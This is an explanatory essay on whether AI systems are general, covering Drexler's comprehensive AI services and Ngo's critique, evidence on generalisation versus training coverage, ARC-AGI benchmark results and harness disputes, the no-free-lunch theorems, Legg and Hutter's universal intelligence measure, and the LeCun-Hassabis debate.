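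A bank or hospital that rents a general model doesn't put in the 100,000 hours itself, though the price of each use covers a small share of them. Setting up the general model takes 1 hour per task, compared with 200 for a specialised one, so renting saves hours from the first task. This probably explains why general models have spread to so many small jobs that nobody would have trained a model for.

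Running costs can reverse the result. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, and the most expensive model it was compared with. Suppose a request costs 5 cents with a general model and one 500th of that with a specialist. If the specialist costs $19,900 more to set up, with work priced at $100 an hour, it saves 4.99 cents per request and pays for itself after about 400,000 requests. A spam filter can handle that many in minutes, so a specialist can be worth the setup cost there, but not for a task that comes up twice a month.

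### Could many narrow services add up to general ability?

A hospital can do far more than any one of its surgeons, pharmacists or accountants. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI can become general in a similar way, through a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job. He calls this *comprehensive AI services*. (A service can draw on broad knowledge and still have a narrow job. A translation system might need to know some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, but all it does is translate.)

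He first observes that people already handle complex work by dividing it. Companies build airliners even though no human has mastered every skill needed to build one. He expects diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover the full range of human knowledge. Even a network trained on what looks like a single task may divide the work internally. He cites a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the small networks came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them those roles.

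The collection needs a way to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. In a toy version with two numbers, for language and medicine, translating a hospital letter might be (0.8, 0.6). One common measure of closeness scales each list to length 1, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A general translator at (1, 0) scores 0.8, a diagnostic system at (0, 1) scores 0.6, and a medical translator at (0.71, 0.71) scores about 0.99, so the task goes to the medical translator. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of tasks, with broader services as larger tiles.

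He argues that a collection of systems can fill any gap in the tasks it covers, because developing a new service is itself a service. If no existing system fits a task, another can choose a design, gather data and train one that does. This is slow the first time but quick afterwards. He would count a collection that can do any task, or build a system that can, as general AI, even if no single system in it were general.

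Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that narrow services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone built a single system with superhuman ability across the board. But he doubted that such a collection could compete with a unified system in the end, for several reasons:

- Many tasks don't split cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, drawing on conversations, essays and background knowledge, and revise it as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay.
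- People use mostly the same mental abilities for different tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build those once, in one system that can also pick up new tasks without retraining.
- Somebody or something has to combine the services for each new task, and doing that well takes a broad understanding of the world. The coordinator may therefore need the general intelligence that the services were supposed to make unnecessary.

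Ngo argued that parts whose roles a system had learned would outperform parts whose roles people had chosen, though he did not object to specialised parts themselves. Drexler's translation example fits Ngo's view at least as well as Drexler's own, because its division of labour came from training.

Language models have since strengthened Ngo's point about shared abilities. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with much of Drexler's report but criticises it for leaving out foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. The report gave the impression that developers would train a model from scratch for each task in the economy. In the cost example, the column for that approach reaches a million hours.

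A general model that calls specialised tools partly fits both Drexler's and Ngo's predictions. GPT-6.2 designed a protein's shape while other models supplied the sequence and screened the candidates, which divided the work among services much as Drexler described. A general model can also write a new program or train a small classifier when no suitable tool exists, which matches Drexler's idea of a service that develops other services. But GPT-6.2 also worked out how two proteins might fit together and wrote the code to explore the possibilities, which is closer to the broad coordinator Ngo expected.

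Researchers could test how much of the breadth comes from the coordinator by replacing it with a simple program that only matches tasks to tools. If the system still handled most unfamiliar requests, that would support Drexler. If it failed whenever a request needed two tools in an unusual order, or a tool that didn't exist yet, the general model would be supplying most of the breadth.

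## Do current models generalise, or were they trained on almost everything?

A general model can draft a contract, fix a program and explain a proof, but its training text contained huge numbers of contracts, programs and proofs. Its breadth might come from abilities that carry over to new tasks, or from *coverage*, the extent to which the tasks people give it resemble those it trained on.

A test score alone can't show whether a model generalises well or was trained on most of what the test covers. Suppose a model gets 95% of familiar tasks right but only 45% of new ones. If 90% of the test is familiar to it, it scores 90%. A second model that is equally accurate on familiar tasks, but familiar with only 50% of the test, would have to get 85% of the new tasks right to match that score. Developers can also raise the first model's score from 70% to 90% by increasing the familiar share of the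 test from 50% to 90%, without making the model any better at new tasks.

### The case that little is new to them

This objection has grown stronger since 2024, because developers now deliberately train models on more kinds of tasks. After a model has learned from text, they train it further by reinforcement learning in practice *environments*, such as a copy of a shopping site or a spreadsheet program, with software that checks whether the model finished the job. Several companies make and sell these environments. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year.

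Patel argued in December 2025 that this spending is a bad sign for generality. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day use, and if models were about to learn on the job as people do, building in all these skills beforehand would be pointless. A month earlier, Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, had gone on Patel's podcast and described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first.

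On this view, AI companies have partly returned to the expert-system approach. Contractors still question specialists, but they write exercises and marking schemes instead of rules. The model learns the rules from these, which saves a lot of labour, but people still extend its range one subject at a time.

Spending on task-specific training is weaker evidence against generalisation than it seems. Surgeons train for years, and this doesn't show that they lack general intelligence. A company that wants a model to fill in spreadsheets correctly 99% of the time would pay to train it on that task even if the model could manage 80% without any practice.

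### Buying skill with data

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, set out the theory behind this objection before any of this happened. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from how efficiently a system acquires it, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. A developer with unlimited data, or unlimited knowledge to build in, can give a system high skill "at any number of tasks", and therefore breadth, even if the system hardly generalises.

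Leaving out some weights, his measure of intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

*GD* / (*P* + *E*)

for the tasks on which the system reaches a given level of skill. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training examples don't already give away. It is zero if the simplest program that fits the examples also handles every test case. *P* is the relevant knowledge that the system starts with (its priors), and *E* is the relevant information it takes in while learning.

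Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a card game for which *GD* is 0.5, and both start with *P* = 0.1. The first needs *E* = 0.4 and scores 0.5/0.5 = 1. The second needs *E* = 2.4 and scores 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, so the first is five times as intelligent by this measure. Nobody can calculate the real quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that does a job, and no procedure can find that length in every case.

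If intelligence is measured as the skill a system gains relative to its priors and experience, it makes little difference whether a language model's training counts as priors or as experience, since both lower the score. A model that learns a new game from three examples looks efficient only if we ignore the trillions of words it was trained on.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one sign of it. A user may also not care how efficiently a system learned. Someone who needs a contract translated, for example, just wants it translated well. Efficient learning matters when a task comes up that nobody prepared the system for.

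### Familiar tasks with a twist

Researchers can test whether a model relies on having seen similar examples by changing a familiar task so that the method stays the same but the usual answers are wrong. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to add numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100 because the digits in each column, including the carried 1, add up to nine, which is written as 10. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. It also did worse at programming in a version of Python that counted positions from one instead of zero, and at judging chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The researchers included simpler questions to check that it had understood the changed rules.

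GPT-4 still usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, at least at first, but the important difference is that a careful person who knows how to carry can get it right by taking more time.

Also in 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues studied whether language models do better when a task or its answer is common. One test used shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of two turns "cat" into "ecv". GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is identical. GPT-4 also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

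Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, have narrowed these gaps. McCoy's team repeated its tests on OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and found large improvements on rare versions of common tasks. But o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, images such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. The models were right about 17% of the time on average, and their errors were mostly the usual number. The same year, Alan Malek and colleagues changed well-known riddles until the answer was trivial. Models that could solve the originals often failed the easy versions by giving the famous solution. A model that solved the originals by a general method should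 also solve the easier versions, so this is good evidence that those models sometimes recalled an answer instead of working one out.

### Does practice in one subject help in others?

If reinforcement learning teaches general reasoning, using it to train a model on mathematics should also help the model with other subjects. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested this in 2025 on more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most had improved at mathematics but not much elsewhere. The team then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Training it to imitate written solutions often damaged its other abilities, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects much better.

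Whether training in one subject improves performance in another seems to depend on how common the second subject is in ordinary training text. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in six subjects. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in such text, improved even when the model practised a different subject. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer, improved mainly when the model practised them directly.

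A possible explanation is that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose the original model has *p* = 0.1 on 80% of problems and no chance on the rest, while the trained model always solves 60% of them and never the rest. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the original solves 8% on average. With 50 tries, the trained model still solves 60%, but the original solves almost 80%. Yang Yue and colleagues found this reversal in several families of models in 2025. Researchers at Nvidia replied within weeks that much longer reinforcement learning, on more varied tasks, produced solutions that the original model never found in any number of tries.

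The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, expect more varied training to solve the problem. Before GPT-3, developers tuned language models separately for each task. Training on a wide enough range of text then made much of that tuning unnecessary. In 2025, the founders predicted that reinforcement learning across thousands of environments would have the same effect, producing models that adapt quickly to tasks outside the training set. They have an obvious interest in this being true, but the π0.7 robot results are consistent with it, since removing the most varied demonstrations reduced performance on new tasks the most. If they are right, adding skills one environment at a time will eventually make a model general, and the objection will no longer apply.

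These studies used small open models from 2025, and AI companies publish little about what their largest models are trained on. A better test would use tasks that nobody outside the testing organisation has been able to train a model on.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed such a test to go with his definition. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later ARC-AGI, and the foundation ARC Prize now runs it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that each have a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, showing a "before" and an "after". The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. In a typical puzzle, the rule might be to colour the inside of every closed outline yellow.

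Each puzzle has its own rule. They require no language or facts about the world, only knowledge that children have by about age four, such as that objects hold together and that things can be counted. Two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles had taken four years to climb from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still saw an ability to adapt to new tasks that no GPT model had shown.

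*ARC-AGI-2*, which ARC Prize released in early 2025, kept the format of the first version but made the puzzles more complex, to measure higher levels of ability more finely. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. By December, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. A system from the company Poetiq reached 54% by using Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that wrote, ran and corrected programs for each puzzle. An observer quoted in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC and might be no use elsewhere. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised, but the system behind it was meant for general use.

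Chollet and colleagues suspected that models were now benefiting from training on similar puzzles. ARC's files contain only numbers, which are conventionally displayed as colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its working that the target was "Green (3)" and the pattern magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It had evidently been trained on plenty of ARC material. A model can't memorise the answers to a private test set, but it can still be trained on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues concluded that models were now overfitting to the format, whether or not anyone intended it, but they couldn't tell how much this had raised scores.

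They also argued more broadly that what a model can reason about depends on its knowledge, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. By their account, AI could reliably automate a task in 2025 if its training text covered the subject well and there was a way to check the answers. They wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce deep innovations were still "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

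But coverage can't fully explain success on these puzzles. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any earlier training. Its designers built in some knowledge of how grids behave, but it started each puzzle from random parameters and learned from that puzzle alone, by looking for the shortest description of the grids.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, replaced puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 hand-designed games that come without instructions. At each step, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of possible actions. The player has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels add new mechanics to the earlier ones.

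The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. To score 100%, a player must finish every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

At launch, the best model scored 0.51%. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their games to find out why the scores were so low, and its findings closely resemble the five-legged dog example. The models kept treating new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. They also identified what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported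 its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus 4.7 kept to that theory and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

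In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a small library for a maze game, with separate programs to find routes, fight guards and predict patrols, and it checked the predictions against what happened. In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

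### Which harness?

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from a dispute that began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

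In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its design, arguing that identical conditions make comparisons between companies fair. Since September it has published both kinds of score. The *standard harness* carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories, using features from the model's developer.

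This table combines the figures above with scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December announcement.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
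| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for each figure, so the adapter entry for Fable 5.2 is an inference. The inference is safe because no model's standard score exceeds 81.2% and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* recognises only the two harnesses. Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% must also be an adapter score for the same reason, so every result above 97% depends on preserved reasoning.

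TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different conditions. Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large rise in about two months.

The adapter seems the better choice for judging whether a model generalises. It adds memory but no strategy. The human testers remembered their earlier thinking, and a person who lost that after every move would play badly too. The adapter also had a far larger effect than more reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and it is fair to count poor note-taking as a weakness, but that is different from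 being unable to cope with a new game.

Scores on these games are harder to interpret when people design a harness for them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against past moves, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% between them and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%, with no change to their parameters. The harness contains no rules of any particular game, so it is general knowledge of roughly the sort Sutton allows. But people supplied the method of investigation, and finding such a method is much of what ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to measure. The team also worked on the public games, reran low-scoring ones with a second model or setting, and kept the better result.

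### High on one version, low on another

Some models do very well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but very poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8%.

Skill at the puzzles apparently didn't transfer to the games. Both tests use coloured grids and draw on the same knowledge from childhood, and a person who can do one can usually make progress with the other. In 2019 it was natural to treat a high ARC score as a sign of general reasoning, as people once did with skill at chess. These models show that a developer can get nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-1 without producing a system that learns simple games.

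But a model could also reason well about grids and still fail the games because it lacks one skill, since the games require exploring, choosing goals and remembering, and the puzzles don't. Memory is a likely candidate, given how much it helped other models. GPT-5.6 Sol was also much better at the puzzles than at the games, and the Zeng team's harness raised its score on the public games from 13% to 95%. Sol apparently already had most of the abilities it needed but didn't use them effectively under the standard harness. It's unclear whether the same is true of the smaller models.

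### How much of the objection is left?

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as real progress in generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and the goal is fixed, whereas real work is messier. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises the whole approach on related grounds, arguing that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class.

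The result refutes a strong version of the objection, that models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have seen. The scored games were not public, each had its own rules, and Astra learned them from fewer moves than people needed. The result is also hard to reconcile with the January 2026 view that AI reasoning stays within what a model already knows, unless "knowledge" includes knowing how to investigate an unfamiliar game.

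The ARC-AGI-3 score does not rule out extensive practice on similar games, because it counts only the moves a player makes in the game itself. Those moves are a small part of *E*, the experience term in Chollet's formula, which also includes what the model learned beforehand. Twenty-five of the games are public, and developers could have built hundreds more in the same style to train on in the more than five months before Astra's release. There is no public information on whether they did. If they did, Astra's achievement would be narrower but still considerable, since practice on some games would have taught it to learn other games as fast as people do.

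Open systems partly show what produces such scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports scores of 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 using an open Qwen model without internet access. No parameters changed in response to the test games. The agents tried short sequences of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files for later. However, one submission for each benchmark version used parameters from extra reinforcement learning, and Frieder credits the results to a combination of many design and training choices.

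Tests in quite different formats would help, because practice on grid games shouldn't improve scores on them much. One such test measures whether models get better over ten plays of the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially. This is evidence of learning outside ARC's format, but it comes from a single game and dates from several months after models had mastered the puzzles.

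Scores from a new test's first day are probably the most informative, because nobody has had time to train models for it. Models have done badly on this measure every time. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, and the best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored 0.51% on games that untrained people could finish. But the time from launch to mastery has shrunk from about five years for the first version to less than six months for the third. Faster generalisation could explain this, as could companies building practice material more quickly.

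ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If the leading models do well in its first week, training on similar tasks will be a poor explanation for their success. If they fail, comparing them with people will take more care than before, because it is not obvious that ordinary people find invention easy. That matters for the criterion Chollet gave in 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

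## Is any intelligence general, including the human kind?

Some researchers object to the question of how general AI systems are, because they think nothing is generally intelligent, including people. They base part of their case on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, mathematical results from the 1990s showing that if every possible problem counts equally, no learning method does better on average than guessing.

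### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a task has three inputs, A, B and C, and the right answer for each is yes or no. A learner sees the answers for A and B and has to predict the answer for C. The table groups the eight possible sets of answers into pairs that agree on A and B, and shows what two simple rules would predict for C.

| A | B | C in the two cases | "Same as B" predicts | "Opposite of B" predicts |
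| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes or no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes or no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes or no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes or no | no | yes |

In each row, the learner sees the same two answers in both cases, so it makes the same prediction, which is right in one case and wrong in the other. Any rule, including a neural network, therefore gets four out of eight predictions right.

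*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. If there are *n* inputs with *k* possible answers each, and the learner has seen the answers to *m* of them, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) sets of answers fit what it has seen. Each possible answer for the next input is right in *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of those sets. In the example, these numbers are 2 and 1.

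*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits the result for yes-or-no problems to Cullen Schaffer (1994) and David Wolpert (1996). In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a version for search, which shows that no method of looking for the highest point beats trying new places at random when averaged equally over all possible landscapes.

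### Why learning works anyway

The theorems assume that every possibility is equally likely. Suppose the two sets in which all three answers match have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. After seeing yes and yes, the learner should expect another yes with probability (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. A learner that predicts a third matching answer whenever A and B match is right two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for a learner that predicts the opposite, if both guess when A and B differ. A learner's preference for some patterns over others before it has any data is its *inductive bias*, and learning works when the preferred patterns are the ones that tend to occur in the world.

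Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems tend strongly towards simple patterns. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a trillion zeros, but most possible strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over all possible datasets is therefore mostly an average over noise, whereas real datasets compress well.

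The team also tested whether one kind of network can exploit this in unrelated subjects. They rearranged tables of data, on topics such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. Neighbouring columns in a table aren't related in the way neighbouring pixels are, yet the networks fitted the true labels better than random labels, and well enough for the team to prove limits on their errors on new cases. GPT-3 gave simple number sequences much higher probability than complicated ones, and even language models with random parameters favoured the simple ones. These results help explain why one design works in so many fields, but they don't show that it is the best for each. An image network could easily do worse than a method made for tables.

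It is harder to say where a good bias comes from. Experience alone does not explain it, because Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to sequences of problems. If every sequence is equally likely, past problems are no guide to the next one. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature is born with a fixed table that gives one of 19 possible answers to each of 19 inputs. Each day brings a new input, and only creatures with the right answer survive. After three days, all the survivors have the right answers for those three inputs. But if the first generation contained every possible table equally often, only 1 in 19 survives the fourth day, the same as on the first, because selection has improved only the answers it tested. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution avoided this problem because molecules can form simple computing machines,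 so simple functions were common from the start.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter built the preference for simplicity into a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

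Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*.

- The **agent**, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The formula places no conditions on how it works inside.
- An **environment**, μ, determines what the agent observes and which rewards it gets. Chess against a particular opponent could be one. The set *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
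- The **score**, *V*(π, μ), is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- The **complexity**, *K*(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- The **weight**, 2^(−*K*(μ)), halves with every extra bit. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000, and one of 20 bits about 1/1,000,000.

Equal weights would not work, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5. Both rules fit the four numbers, so only a preference for simplicity favours 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*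 (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

The weights favor breadth. Suppose a specialist scores a perfect 1 in one 20-bit environment and 0 everywhere else, while a weak learner scores just 0.1 in one 10-bit environment. The weak learner's total is about 100 times as high. Legg and Hutter accordingly rate Deep Blue very low, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation and usually picks the best, because that program gains at least some reward in a great many environments. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty, so a very complicated environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does still gets a tiny weight, even though it is easy.

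Like Chollet's measure, Υ depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable". A computer could keep improving its estimate, but nobody would know how far off the estimate still was.

The result also depends on the choice of *reference machine*, in effect the programming language in which the descriptions are written. Switching languages changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, and Legg and Hutter expect this to be small for reasonable machines. But a translator of only 30 bits can change a weight by a factor of a billion. A language with chess built in would make the description of chess among the shortest, and Deep Blue would do well. Hutter's later paper with Ebtekar and Sutherland treats this as a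 major problem.

They give up on absolute simplicity and measure simplicity relative to the learner's *information vantage point*, meaning everything the learner can already consult. They prove that a rival predictor can beat an ideal learner only to the extent that the rival's code already contains further information about the data. On this account, a specialist's advantage is knowledge it had in advance. But the ideal learner has unlimited computing power, and a real specialist can also win by being faster or using less computation.

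### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument reached a much wider audience in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He called the concept "complete BS". In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had more mildly called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer".

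His reason was that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are worse than machines at chess because they have too little memory to explore many lines of play, and other animals are better than people at some tasks. In his view, people overestimate their range because they can think only of problems they are able to grasp: "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (quoted in Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*).

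Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains and the large models behind current AI are approximate *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can run any program, and so can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

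Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post replying to LeCun, separates *universality*, competence at all possible tasks, from *generality*, the capacity to become competent in new domains by learning. LeCun denies that people have universality, and Hassabis never claimed they do. Chess is also a poor example of human narrowness, because losing to Stockfish shows a limit on a person's skill, not their breadth.

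Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that human intelligence isn't general in any formal sense. He says "general" has no meaning until someone states which tasks count, how often each comes up, and how much time, memory and computation the system may use. Even then, a small change in the mix of tasks can remove the label. Suppose "general" means succeeding at 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds at 96%. If the mix changes so that the system fails another 2% of tasks, its score drops to 94% and it no longer qualifies, even though it can do everything it could before. That is a good reason not to take the label too seriously.

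There is also a factual disagreement about how much people can learn with the brains and lifetimes they actually have. The Turing machine argument leaves much of this open because it assumes enough time. A laptop with enough memory could also run any program, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. The hard part is finding the right program. Suppose someone has to work out a cipher from examples and knows the method, but not which of 2^128 possible keys was used. The complete rule fits in a short program, so it is simple by Legg and Hutter's measure, but trying every key at a trillion a second would take about 10 billion billion years.

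LeCun's side has the opposite problem, because counting possible rules makes human blind spots look enormous by including a vast number of problems that have no pattern to find. A brain can hold only a minute fraction of all possible rules. But most rules that give a yes or a no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, which would fill about 144,000 terabytes. Nobody would want to learn such a rule, and no other learner could work it out from a few examples.

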